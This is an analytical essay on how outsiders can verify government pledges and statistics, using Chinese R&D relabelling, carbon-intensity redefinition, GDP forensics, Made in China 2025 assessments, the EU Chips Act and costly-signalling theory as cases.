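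A hypothetical firm with sales of 300 million yuan needs to spend 9 million on R&D to qualify. Relabeling expenses equal to 0.8% of its sales as R&D adds 2.4 million yuan, more than a quarter of the requirement. If the firm qualifies and makes a profit of 20 million, the lower tax rate saves it 2 million a year. The only downside is a small risk that an auditor will question whether an office manager is really a researcher.

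The firms seem to have relabelled only where it was easy. The researchers found no sign that they understated their sales, although that would also have raised R&D as a share of sales. Customers and suppliers report the same transactions to the tax authority for value-added tax, so a false figure for sales or purchases would have risked conflicting with someone else's invoice. A manager's time was easier to relabel because nobody outside the firm has a record of how it was spent.

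Using a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling, Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. This figure is less certain than the clustering. Some firms may have cut office spending to pay for research, and others may have started to record research they had not counted before, either of which would lower administrative costs without any misreporting. But it is unlikely that so many firms had innocent reasons to make the change exactly at the threshold for their size.

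Business R&D rose from 0.5% of China's GDP in 1996 to over 1.5% in 2011, about the same share as Canada's, but other economists had found that it did surprisingly little for productivity. Chen and colleagues think the return looked low because relabelling had added spending that wasn't on research. They estimate that doubling real R&D raises a firm's productivity by 9%. An outsider who saw only the spending total would have overestimated how much research firms were doing and underestimated how much it raised productivity.

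Rewarding any vaguely defined category encourages the same behaviour, and "AI" is defined much more vaguely than "research". A firm can call old software an AI system without lying outright.

### Changed definitions

A government can also change what it measures, as China did with its binding target to cut carbon intensity (carbon dioxide per unit of economic output) by 18% in 2021–2025. In September 2025 the environment minister admitted that the country's carbon-intensity targets had become "more challenging" to meet. The plan that followed in March 2026 still put the cut at 17.7%, and a deputy minister presented the same figure among China's achievements in October, according to Xinhua's *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path* (2026).

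The old measure, which gave a cut of only 12.4%, covered all use of fossil fuels, including the coal and oil that chemical plants turn into products such as plastic. It left out the carbon dioxide that industrial processes release without burning fuel, mainly in making cement. The government has not published the full new definition, but Myllyvirta points to a footnote in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which refers to emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". The new measure appears to include process emissions from cement and exclude fossil fuels used as raw materials. Both changes made the reported cut larger, because cement production had fallen by about 30% since 2020 in the property slump, while the use of fossil fuels as raw materials had grown by 13% a year.

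Myllyvirta noticed the revision because anyone could reproduce the old figures. Multiplying official coal, oil and gas consumption by the official emission factors, then dividing by official GDP, gave nearly the same result as the government's. The same calculation did not match the new figure.

Even the wider definition doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. On the old measure, emissions rose by about 1,430 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025. Myllyvirta estimates that the new coverage should have reduced the rise to about 1,070 million tonnes, but the official figure implies only 690 million. The missing 380 million tonnes could be emissions that the new definition leaves out, or chemical plant emissions that nobody is measuring properly.

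In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, three energy specialists defend the change. They argue that cement and steel plants now face a binding limit on emissions it did not previously cover, and that other countries will judge China's international pledge by its full emissions inventory, whatever the domestic measure covers. They also warn that estimates like Myllyvirta's depend on GDP figures that statisticians later revise, and on assumptions about industries that publish little data. These are reasonable points, and a government that only wanted to announce success could have chosen a definition that took it past 18%.

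Still, the defenders themselves estimate the cut at 13 to 15% on the old measure. The yearly official figures add up to 13%, according to Eco-Business' *China’s new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*. Every estimate on the old measure falls well short of the target, so an outsider can conclude that China missed it without knowing why the government changed the measure. A better measure is a good reason to set the next target differently, but it can't show that a government kept a promise it made under the old one.

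The new definition also affects the next target. According to the London School of Economics, China would have needed to cut carbon intensity by 23% in 2026–2030 on the old measure to keep its promise of a 65% cut between 2005 and 2030. The new plan sets a target of 17% on the new measure. In 2024 the government had also stopped counting fossil fuels used as raw materials and all non-fossil energy in its measure of energy use per unit of output.

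Changing a definition is less risky for officials than giving a false figure, because they can disclose the change in a footnote and often have a respectable technical argument for it. The best protection is for outsiders to record the definition when the government announces a target and, if possible, work out how to calculate the result themselves.

### Checking the figures from outside

The simplest check on China's local growth figures is to compare them with the national figure. Ni and Jiang, giving larger economies more weight, found that from 1999 to 2016 the average city reported growth of 11.73% a year and the average province 11.06%, while national growth was 9.33%. The parts of a country can't on average grow so much faster than the whole. In the first half of 2014, the provinces' GDP added up to 12.56% more than the national figure. Some of the excess came from honest double counting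 of companies that operate in several provinces, but the national statisticians knew that some of it didn't, and they adjusted the local figures downwards.

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, used value-added tax receipts to test whether national statisticians had adjusted local figures enough. Firms pay this tax on the difference between what they sell and what they buy, so receipts should grow roughly in line with output. Local officials gain little by inflating receipts, because they have to back any claim of higher revenue with actual money. The paper found that local exaggeration got worse after 2008 but that the national adjustment didn't grow to match. It estimated that China's growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official figure.

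Tax receipts can diverge from output for other reasons, such as weaker collection or rule changes, and China was extending value-added tax to new industries during this period. This is less of a concern because the researchers got a similar answer from other local indicators that officials are less likely to manipulate. If they are right, the national growth target, which predicted official growth very accurately from 2012 to 2019, predicted actual growth much less accurately.

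Many economists think China's national statistics are usable, and Ni and Jiang list several of them. In 2014, Carsten Holz found no compelling evidence that anyone had falsified national GDP. In 2011, Mehrotra and Pääkkönen combined 83 economic indicators and found that the combined measure moved closely with official GDP. In 2016, Emi Nakamura and colleagues checked the official figures against the share of their budgets that families spent on food, which falls as families get richer. They found that the official figures were too smooth, hiding some of the good and bad years, but did not systematically overstate growth.

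These findings conflict with the tax study less than they seem. The defenders mostly examined years before 2012, and the tax study found that the national adjustment was adequate until about 2008. China's statistics could have been fairly good for a long time and then worsened as growth slowed and the targets became harder to meet.

Proxies can also make good statistics look bad. Thomas Rawski argued in 2001 that China's growth since 1997 was at most a third of the official figure, citing as part of his evidence that energy use had fallen while GDP rose. China's statisticians later revised their coal figures for those years sharply upwards because they had missed a lot of production from small mines, so the energy data were less reliable than Rawski had assumed.

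Outsiders can use night-time light to check GDP figures because governments don't report it. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) uses satellite images from 1992 to 2013 to compare how much reported GDP rises in democracies and autocracies when they get brighter. In an invented example, a 10% increase in light might go with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but 4% more in autocracies. Either autocracies produce more for the same increase in light, or they exaggerate. Martínez concluded that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy really grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

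Martínez still found the gap after allowing for other differences that might affect autocracies' lighting, such as having more industry or fewer cities. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. It was absent among the poorest countries, which can lose access to cheap loans if they report too much income, and appeared once countries had become too rich to qualify. Lighting habits wouldn't depend on whether a country qualifies for development loans, so this pattern is better evidence of exaggeration than the 35% figure.

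The satellite data that Martínez relied on had serious faults as a measure of economic growth. The sensors couldn't distinguish a bright city centre from a very bright one, the images were blurred, and farms and many services can grow without using more lamps. The economists Xi Chen and William Nordhaus found in 2011 that light adds useful information mainly for countries with poor statistics and very little for countries with good ones. John Gibson and colleagues found in 2021 that light from these older satellites was a poor guide to GDP outside cities. These faults make the comparison between countries less precise, but they would create a false gap between autocracies and democracies only if they affected the two groups differently.

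Light is less reliable for judging a single country. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used it to decide how much weight to give other indicators of Chinese growth, and found that the economy grew considerably faster than the government reported between 2003 and 2012. China may be an exception to Martínez's average. Ni and Jiang use a related method to estimate how much individual cities exaggerate, but they assume that true growth across all cities averages out to the national figure, so their estimates can show which cities exaggerate more but can't test the national figure. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) use the gap between light and official GDP to measure how much each province manipulates its figures.

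The clearest evidence comes from air pollution, because the date when each city's monitoring changed is known. Chinese cities had targets for cleaner air, and for years local staff handled the readings. From 2012, the government installed automatic monitors that sent data straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and colleagues, compared readings just before and after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne dust and soot, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

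The air can't have become a third dirtier in every city on the day its monitor changed, so the old readings were too low, although honest mistakes and poor equipment may explain some of the gap. Two earlier studies point to deliberate manipulation. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found in 2014 that many cities reported suspiciously few days with pollution just above the limit for a "blue sky" day. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found in 2017 that provinces with a ceiling on accidental deaths reported totals just below it far more often than just above it.

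### What a report of success is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks, before any results come in, that there is a probability p that a government will meet a target. Let f be the chance that officials report a missed target as met, whether by lying, relabelling or redefining. If officials always report real successes, the probability that they met the target, given that they say so, is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

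With 100 targets and p at 0.5, officials meet 50 and miss 50. If f is 0.1, they report 5 of the misses as successes, so 50 of the 55 reported successes are real, or 91%. If f is 0.8, they report 40 of the misses as successes, so only 50 of the 90 reported successes are real, or 56%, barely above the 50% an outsider would have estimated before the report.

| Chance of meeting the target beforehand (p) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.4 | f = 0.8 |
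|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 22% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 96% | 92% |

The difficulty of the target matters as much as the honesty of the officials. A report that a fairly honest government has met a very ambitious target (p = 0.1, f = 0.1) is slightly less believable than a report that a dishonest government has met a target it had an even chance of meeting. People tend to consider only whether they trust the government, so they are too suspicious of easy successes and too ready to believe spectacular ones from governments they like.

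Nobody knows f exactly, but a government's record can put an upper limit on it. The share of targets that officials report as met can't be lower than f, since it includes every real success as well as the false ones. In 2025, 16 of China's 31 provinces reported growth below their own targets. Only 48% claimed success, so f for provincial growth targets that year was probably below a half. A record with no failures sets no such limit. By CSIS's count, China fulfilled all 28 targets in its plan for 2011–2015. The record would look the same if the planners had done very well or if they reported every target as met regardless of the results. An outsider who believes the second explanation should learn nothing from the reports.

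The share of prefectures' narrow successes that were real depends on whether officials falsified figures or raised production to meet the target. Of the 207 results closest to the target, 171 just met it and 36 just missed. If the results would have split evenly without officials' intervention, about 104 would have met the target anyway and about 67 met it because of officials' actions. If all 67 were false, only 61% of the narrow successes were real. If four-fifths of them came from extra production, as Chen found for the jump in manufacturers' output, 92% were real. Both calculations assume that the 67 would otherwise have just missed the target.

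A proxy can then move the estimate a long way. If p is 0.5 and f is 0.8, a report of success leaves the outsider at 56%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that electricity use rises in line with the official figure 90% of the time when the success is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. If electricity use did rise in line, the probability goes up to 79%. If it didn't, the probability falls to 15%. The proxy has to be something the same officials don't control. An official who can edit both the output and the electricity figures will make them agree, and the false electricity figures would then raise the outsider's confidence for no reason.

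The formula also assumes that nobody hides a success. Soviet managers did, to keep their next target low, and poor countries that want to keep their cheap loans have a reason to do the same. If officials conceal a share h of their real successes, p becomes p(1 − h) wherever it stands alone in the formula. With p at 0.5, f at 0.8 and h at 0.2, a report of success is correct exactly half the time, so the outsider learns nothing from it. For local leaders in China, who compete with each other for promotion, h is probably close to zero.

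## How did earlier technology plans turn out, and why do their graders disagree?

Outsiders who distrust a government's own reports can grade its plan, but they may disagree. In May 2015 China's State Council issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to make the country a leader in ten advanced industries, including chips, robots, aircraft, ships and electric cars. In 2024 a Hong Kong newspaper concluded that China had met 86% of the plan's targets. A year later, the staff of a commission that advises the US Congress concluded that China had broadly met its goals in only about half of the industries.

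### Where the targets came from

According to The Wire China (2025), a magazine about China's economy, official documents on the plan avoided specific production targets because they might have conflicted with China's World Trade Organization commitments. The numbers appeared in October 2015 in a technical roadmap, usually called the Green Book, with over 250 targets. The industry ministry said the roadmap was purely scientific, but a vice-premier, Ma Kai, publicly endorsed it, and most analysts treat it as semi-official. Companies and local governments therefore knew what Beijing wanted, but no official had formally promised to deliver it.

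An advisory committee wrote the Green Book with help from 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and representatives. *Made in China 2025*, the congressional commission's staff paper (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), finds that the drafters generally started from forecasts of markets and technology. But the State Council's plan also set a political goal for China to supply 70% of its own "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2025. Blaugher and colleagues think the drafters probably raised some targets to fit that goal.

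The numbers support this suspicion. The Green Book set the same 70% target for Chinese firms' share of the robot market, for the share of key robot parts made in China, and for the share of high-value medical devices that hospitals buy from domestic producers. Separate forecasts for such different products would be unlikely to all come out at 70%. In 2015 Chinese firms had 18% of the robot market and less than 20% of the market for several kinds of advanced medical device. By 2024 China was well short of all three targets. Chinese firms had 52% of the robot market, for example.

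It was also unclear what 70% self-sufficiency meant. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, found that the Green Book used at least three measures. These were the share of the market supplied by goods made in China, whoever owned the factory; the share supplied by goods that Chinese firms had designed and produced; and the share of parts that were both made in China and under Chinese control. An executive told them that companies had been "quietly told" that foreign firms' production in China could count. A German company that moved a factory to Shanghai would raise China's self-sufficiency on the first measure but not the others.

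The plan alarmed foreign governments, and the United States cited it to justify tariffs in 2018. Around April of that year, Beijing stopped mentioning the plan and told Chinese media to do the same, although the subsidies continued. Outsiders therefore did most of the grading. The advisory committee revised the Green Book in 2017, 2019 and 2023, but Blaugher and colleagues graded China against the 2015 version, which is the right choice for judging whether China followed through.

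### The graders and their yardsticks

The 86% comes from the South China Morning Post, which is owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. For its article *Made in China 2025*, reporters compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources, then counted how many China had achieved. The headline presented the result as proof that American tariffs and sanctions were ineffective. The article described only some of the goals, so readers can't check the rest of the count.

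Blaugher and colleagues work for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a taxpayer-funded body that Congress created in 2000. They looked at world market shares, the share of products made domestically, and whether China had developed particular technologies. They judged that China had met most of its main goals in electric vehicles, power equipment, medicine, ships and space, which they counted separately from aviation although the plan treated the two as one industry.

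The EU Chamber of Commerce in China is a lobby group for European companies, with nearly 1,700 paying members. Its *Made in China 2025* (2025) rated how close each industry was to leading the world, using desk research and members' opinions. Blaugher and colleagues read the ratings as showing a Chinese lead in ships, electric vehicles and power equipment, and heavy reliance on foreign suppliers in the other seven industries. NBC Connecticut's *Where 'Made in China 2025' missed the mark* (2025), a story from the broadcaster CNBC, names ships, high-speed rail and electric cars as the three leaders, as does the University of Jena. The Chamber published the ratings as a graphic, which may be why readers disagree about them.

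Boullenois and colleagues work for Rhodium Group, a research firm, and wrote their report for the US Chamber of Commerce, the main lobby group for American business. Their four tests for each industry were whether China had become less dependent on imports, whether it had become less dependent on foreign companies, whether its firms were globally competitive, and whether they led in technology. Only rail and power equipment were strong on all four.

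The table compares these grades with those from The Wire China and from *Made in China 2025* (Mischer, 2025), a commentary for MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin. The first column of grades adds up the individual targets that Blaugher and colleagues assessed.

| Industry | Blaugher and colleagues: targets met | Boullenois and colleagues: four tests | The Wire China | Mischer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
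| Chips and other IT | 0 of 3 (chips only) | 4 mixed | Failure | Moderate |
| Machine tools and robots | 1 of 5 | 3 mixed, 1 weak | Success | Limited |
| Aviation and space | 4 of 12 | 1 mixed, 3 weak | Failure | Limited |
| Ships | 1 of 3 | 1 strong, 3 mixed | Success | Moderate |
| Rail | 1 of 2 | 4 strong | Success | Strong |
| Electric and fuel-saving vehicles | 3 of 3 | 4 mixed | Success | Strong |
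| Power equipment | 1 of 2 | 4 strong | Success | Strong |
| Farm machinery | 0 of 3 | 2 strong, 2 mixed | Undecided | Moderate |
| New materials | 0 of 2 (both unclear) | 1 mixed, 2 weak | Undecided | Moderate |
| Medicines and medical devices | 3 of 5 | 2 mixed, 2 weak | Success | Moderate |

### Why the grades differ

The graders mostly agree on the facts but judge them by different criteria. In rail, for example, they agree that China builds excellent high-speed trains. The Green Book also wanted 40% of the industry's sales to come from abroad by 2025, and CRRC, the state train maker, reached about 16%, partly because China was building so much railway at home. Blaugher and colleagues counted this as a miss, while the other graders gave more weight to the quality of the trains.

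The Wire China counted the robots installed in Chinese factories, which were more than 40% of the world's total by 2023, while Blaugher and colleagues looked at who made the robots. Blaugher and colleagues also counted China as having met its target of having one or two of the world's top five robot companies, because Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, had bought the German robot firm Kuka. The Green Book, which set the target, didn't specify how a company should get into the top five.

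In medicine, the Green Book's target was 5 to 10 new drugs approved by foreign regulators, and American regulators had approved seven. Boullenois and colleagues found that China still relied heavily on foreign companies for drugs. Both can be true, because a country can develop seven approved drugs and still need foreign companies for hundreds of others.

Grades can also depend on which year's data the grader uses. Blaugher and colleagues put the domestic share of the farm machinery market at 90% in 2023, short of the 95% target. Mischer puts it at 95% in 2025, which would meet the target.

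The South China Morning Post and the congressional staff probably disagree in large part because they chose different sets of targets. Of the 40 targets in Blaugher and colleagues' tables, China met 14, missed 19 and had mixed results on 5, and the other 2 were too vague to judge. The newspaper found that China had met 86% of 260 goals, which leaves about 36 unmet. If all 19 misses are among those 36, China missed only about 17 of the other 220 goals and met 92% of them. Both counts could therefore be correct if the staff looked mainly at the harder targets. The two may also have graded some targets differently, since the newspaper thought China had achieved most of its chip goals and the staff thought it had achieved none of the three they examined.

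China met a larger share of the 40 targets that were about technology than of those about markets. It met seven of the 12 that were purely about developing a technology, such as landing a rover on Mars or running trains at 350 km/h. It met only two of the 16 that were purely about replacing foreign suppliers at home, and four of the ten about world market share or leading global firms. The remaining two mixed these categories. The sample is small and seven of the 19 misses were in aviation, but the difference makes sense. A government can pay engineers to build something that works, but to win 70% of a market, its firms also have to persuade customers to give up a foreign product they trust.

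Who backs a grader explains its marks less well than one might expect. The South China Morning Post's high mark fits its argument that sanctions had failed. But the office of Marco Rubio, then a US senator and a long-standing critic of Beijing, also gave high marks in a 2024 report, which found that China led the world or had made substantial progress in every industry except farm machinery. High marks can be used to argue that American pressure is useless or that the US should apply more of it.

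A grader's funding may have more influence on the questions it asks. The chambers of commerce represent foreign companies, so reports by or for them concentrate on whether China still needs foreign companies. Their members' opinions are useful because they compete with Chinese firms every day, but a company that has just lost a big contract may overrate its rival. Some graders also worked from the same material. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy*, the Chamber found and translated the Green Book in late 2015, and several later assessments, including the EU Chamber's first, used that translation. Agreement among these graders about what the targets were is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

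### Success that came before the plan

Boullenois and colleagues mainly graded where each industry stood in 2023, not how far it had come since 2015. This makes a large difference for rail and power equipment, the two industries that passed all four tests. Chinese firms already had about 85% of the domestic high-speed rail market by 2009, and Boullenois and colleagues left rail out of most of their analysis because it had basically reached self-sufficiency and technological leadership by 2015. In power equipment, Chinese wind turbine makers had over 95% of their home market by 2015, already above the Green Book's 80% target for new energy equipment, though solar panels did gain a lot during the plan. An outsider can learn almost nothing from an industry meeting a target it had already reached when the plan began.

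A country's world market share also depends on output in other countries. Chinese shipyards delivered only 15% more tonnage in 2024 than in 2015, according to The Wire China, but their share of world deliveries rose from 36% to 53% because yards in other countries had closed or shrunk. The rise in share therefore exaggerates how much Chinese shipbuilding grew.

Working out how much the plan itself achieved is even harder. Average government grants to listed companies rose by 80% between 2015 and 2023, but companies outside the ten industries gained at least as much as those inside them. Tax breaks for innovation were more closely aimed at the plan's industries and grew faster. Boullenois and colleagues cite a 2024 study of individual firms that found the plan's subsidies went into research but did little for productivity or profits. Many makers of electric vehicles, the plan's most celebrated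 success, were losing money in a price war by 2025.

Some successes are also less certain than they look. The EU Chamber found that Chinese manufacturers had reached the plan's target of spending 1.68% of revenue on research and development. But an earlier study of Chinese tax records estimated that about a quarter of manufacturers' reported research spending was relabelled from other costs, so outsiders should be more cautious about this result than about the number of trains or electric cars.

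### Chips

The best-known failure is China's goal of making half of the chips it uses by 2020. It reportedly made 16.6% of them that year. China also missed its goal of supplying half of its own chipmaking equipment by 2020, and was at 16% in late 2024.

The 50% figure was a projection that foreign analysts turned into a goal. Unlike the Green Book's chapters on other industries, its chapter on chips gave a baseline scenario of how the industry and its market would grow. Blaugher and colleagues explain this in a footnote but still call the projections goals. Dan Kim and John VerWey, who studied the figures for the US International Trade Commission, found that the projections relied on "highly questionable assumptions" and overstated how competitive Chinese chipmakers already were. The 33-point miss is therefore partly the result of a bad forecast, and it would be unfair to treat it as a broken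 promise.

American export controls are a weak explanation for the 2020 result. The US blacklisted Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment company, in 2019, but it began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole only in October 2022, almost two years after the deadline. The controls probably slowed China's progress after that.

Chinese chipmaking grew a great deal in the meantime. China's share of the world's manufacturing capacity for older-generation chips, which go into cars, appliances and most other electronics, rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Its capacity for these chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand. Blaugher and colleagues call the 33% figure market share in one place, but it measures what factories could make, and some of that capacity may stand idle. In early 2024 the state-backed company SMIC became the world's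 third-largest contract chipmaker, with 6% of the industry's revenue.

Self-sufficiency can stay low during a boom like this because it is a ratio:

self-sufficiency = chips made at home ÷ chips used at home.

Suppose an imaginary country makes $10 billion worth of chips and uses $100 billion worth. Ten years later, it makes $30 billion worth and uses $200 billion worth. Its output has tripled, but its self-sufficiency has risen only from 10% to 15%. China's electronics industry bought over 30% of the world's chips in 2022, so its chipmakers were trying to meet a large and growing demand.

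Older chips are also cheap. China had a third of the capacity for making them but accounted for only 11% of the value added by the world's chip industry in 2022. The most valuable chips, including those that train AI models, need newer processes. SMIC made a fairly advanced chip for Huawei using older equipment that the controls didn't cover, but many of the chips were faulty. Chinese equipment makers met less than 10% of domestic demand for the machines that make chips at 20 to 14 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the leading factories were at 5 nanometres by 2020. An American industry group expects China's share of all chipmaking to fall from 24% in 2022 to 21% in 2032, even while it dominates the older kinds.

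An outsider interested in AI should therefore ask which chips a figure covers. Anyone who dismissed the plan because of the 16.6% would have been surprised by the growth in older chips, and the 33% might have led others to overestimate how many AI chips China could make. The state put more than $150 billion into the industry between 2014 and 2024. That spending was a good sign of the government's priorities, but China still wasn't making half of its chips by 2020 or, on Blaugher and colleagues' estimate of 30%, by 2025.

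### What went with targets met and missed

Blaugher and colleagues found that China did best where newcomers could enter the industry cheaply, where foreign firms shared their technology, where no foreign brand was entrenched, and where firms could improve a product gradually on the factory floor. It did worst where a few foreign firms guarded decades of know-how, or where progress depended on basic research.

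China was building a larger high-speed rail network than all other countries combined. From 2004 it let foreign train makers bid for contracts only if they worked with Chinese partners and shared their designs, and Siemens, Kawasaki and others accepted. Beijing couldn't do the same with advanced chips, because its export factories needed foreign chips and would have suffered if the suppliers had refused. It tried joint ventures in aviation, but only three companies make commercial jet engines, and they didn't share their technology. By 2024 China's C919 airliner, which uses imported engines, met 7% of domestic demand against a target of 10%.

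Control over buyers also helped. The central government subsidized electric cars only if they had Chinese batteries, and cities bought electric buses and taxis. China reached its target of 3 million electric vehicles in 2021, four years early. But subsidies for buying Chinese farm machines didn't stop large farms from choosing brands such as John Deere, because a low purchase price doesn't make up for a breakdown at harvest. Even public hospitals, which the state runs, bought only about a quarter of their imaging equipment from Chinese makers in 2024.

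Boullenois and colleagues have a similar list, with an apparent conflict over capital. They found that Chinese firms advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support), or were too new to have a global leader, but Blaugher and colleagues list heavy upfront investment as an obstacle. Both are probably right, because the state could supply the money but couldn't buy know-how that its owners refused to sell. Battery factories mostly need money, while factories for the most advanced chips also need that know-how.

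These explanations come from people who already knew the results, and with ten industries and four or more conditions it is easy to find a story that fits. Drones don't fit well, because the Green Book gave them only vague goals, yet a Chinese company, DJI, took almost 70% of the world market. Still, an outsider in 2015 could have found out who owned the crucial know-how in each industry, whether the industry was already growing fast and whether the state controlled the customers. Those facts would have predicted the results in rail, power equipment, aircraft and advanced chips much better than the targets did. They would have helped less with electric cars, whose rise surprised even the plan's drafters. The drafters had written many of their targets for petrol engines.

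### Europe's 20% and its auditors

The European Union aims to produce 20% by value of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted this target in 2021 and later made it the main goal of the Chips Act, a 2023 law to support the industry. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the Act was "very unlikely" to be enough to reach the target.

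The auditors based this partly on the Commission's own forecast, published in July 2024, that the EU's share would be 11.7% in 2030. The Commission had put the 2020 share at 10%, so it expected to gain 1.7 of the 10 percentage points it had promised. The forecast was already public, but the auditors compared it with the target in an official document five years before the deadline.

They also found that the starting figure didn't match the target. The 10% was the share of revenue across the whole chip industry that went to companies with headquarters in the EU. The target was about making cutting-edge chips in Europe, which the Commission had defined partly as chips below 5 nanometres. In 2020 no factory in the EU could make chips smaller than 22 nanometres, so by that definition Europe was starting from zero. Because of this mismatch, an official in 2030 could report the share of revenue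 instead of the share of cutting-edge production, and it is bound to look better if Europe still makes few of those chips.

In 2013 the Commission had already set out to reverse the decline in Europe's share of world chip production, which would have required doubling the value of its output by 2020 to 2025. Europe's capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but other regions grew faster and its share fell. Chinese shipyards, by contrast, raised their share by 17 points with 15% more output. The Commission never fully evaluated why the 2013 strategy fell short, and it skipped the usual impact assessment for the Chips Act because of the post-pandemic chip shortage. The auditors noted that many of the old strategy's measures ran only until 2020, so a replacement was overdue before the shortage began.

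The target was also beyond the Commission's control. Of the €86 billion or more that the Act was supposed to bring in by 2030, the Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion. The rest was to come mostly from national governments and companies, and the Commission had no power to coordinate what governments spent. The auditors looked at national plans in the countries they visited, and none included a figure for that country's contribution to the 20%. Officials and chipmakers told the auditors they saw the target as aspirational.

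Someone studying China from abroad would struggle to get admissions like these. The auditors could interview officials, examine individual projects and search the Commission's databases, where they found over 400 grants of state aid to ten chip companies. They still couldn't establish how much public money had gone into the industry, because the Commission, which was following some of the planned factories through press releases, didn't know either.

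The auditors recommended an urgent "reality check" on the target during 2025 and a new, realistic strategy in 2026. They can't order the Commission to follow their advice, change the target or make governments spend more. But the Commission proposed a revised law, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) shows that it came with an impact assessment, which the first Act had lacked. The revision also covers older, mainstream chips. European companies' shortages during the pandemic had mostly been of these chips, and the auditors had doubted whether the first Act paid enough attention to them. It is hard to tell how much the audit influenced the revision, since the industry and national governments were complaining too.

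Europe's position has hardly changed. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the EU's share of world chip production at less than 10%. The Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, welcomed the audit report and, in the same document, recalled the target of "at least 20%".

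## Which signals have predicted that a pledge would be kept?

An outsider in 2015 could have forecast much of the Made in China 2025 record from facts about each industry, such as who owned the know-how. Outsiders can also judge a promise by what the government would lose by breaking it. Political scientists have a theory of which promises a sincere government would make and an insincere one would avoid, but their tests have mostly measured what people believe rather than what governments do. The best evidence on which promises governments keep comes from research on climate policy, summits and treaties.

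### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to make a signal costly. It can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, usually by making the promise in front of voters or allies. Or it can sink costs by spending something now that it won't get back whatever it does next. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Those distinctions allow four combinations, and the paper adds the other two.

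A sender bears an instalment cost in the future, whatever it does. It bears a reducible cost immediately, but can recover some or all of it by keeping its word. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that country, construction is a sunk cost and running the base is an instalment cost. Building bomb shelters is a reducible cost, because they are useless in peacetime but save lives if the government carries out a threat to fight.

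The CSET researchers who applied this theory to AI in 2023 gave examples of all four kinds.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Publicly promising to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building facilities for testing AI systems |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
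| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Investing in more interpretable AI models |

Interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, cost extra to develop, but a developer may recover some of that cost by finding faults more easily.

Real signals often mix these kinds. A government that goes on to test AI models will get some value from its testing facilities, so their cost is partly reducible. With instalments, the sender may stop paying. For example, a government can announce ten years of funding for chip accounting and cancel it in the second year. Quek notes that such a signal may need some form of hand-tying to back it up.

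Quek also tested how believable each kind is. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a territorial dispute in which Country X threatened war with Country Z. Each person read about one kind of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

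| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the tied-hands and sunk-cost threats more believable, but low costs did not. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a government that could accept a high cost but chooses a low one looks half-hearted. The rise for instalment costs, from 4.00 to 4.35, could easily be due to chance. Only reducible costs made threats more believable at both the high and low levels.

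This result calls for caution because the ratings differed even at a cost of 0, when X had nothing at stake in any of the four versions. They should have been about the same, but they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. For three of the four kinds of signal, the wording of the question seems to have changed people's answers more than the cost did. Reducible costs improved the most partly because they started lowest, and at a cost of 10 they were hardly more believable than tied hands.

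X was also an imaginary country that never had to carry out its threat. An earlier experiment by Quek came closer to testing behaviour, because people played a signalling game for real rewards. Quek randomly gave some players high resolve, and they were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal was informative. But the players on the other side backed down equally often whether or not they received it. An outsider who considers what a signal cost its sender may therefore do better than one who reacts as most people do.

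### Why promises to hold back are harder to believe

Political scientists distinguish signalling resolve, as when a government threatens war and wants to look determined, from reassurance, as when it promises to limit its AI and wants to look harmless. Capability pledges are closer to signalling resolve, because the government wants others to believe it will push ahead. Promises to refrain are reassurance, which Yoder (2026) argues is harder in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*.

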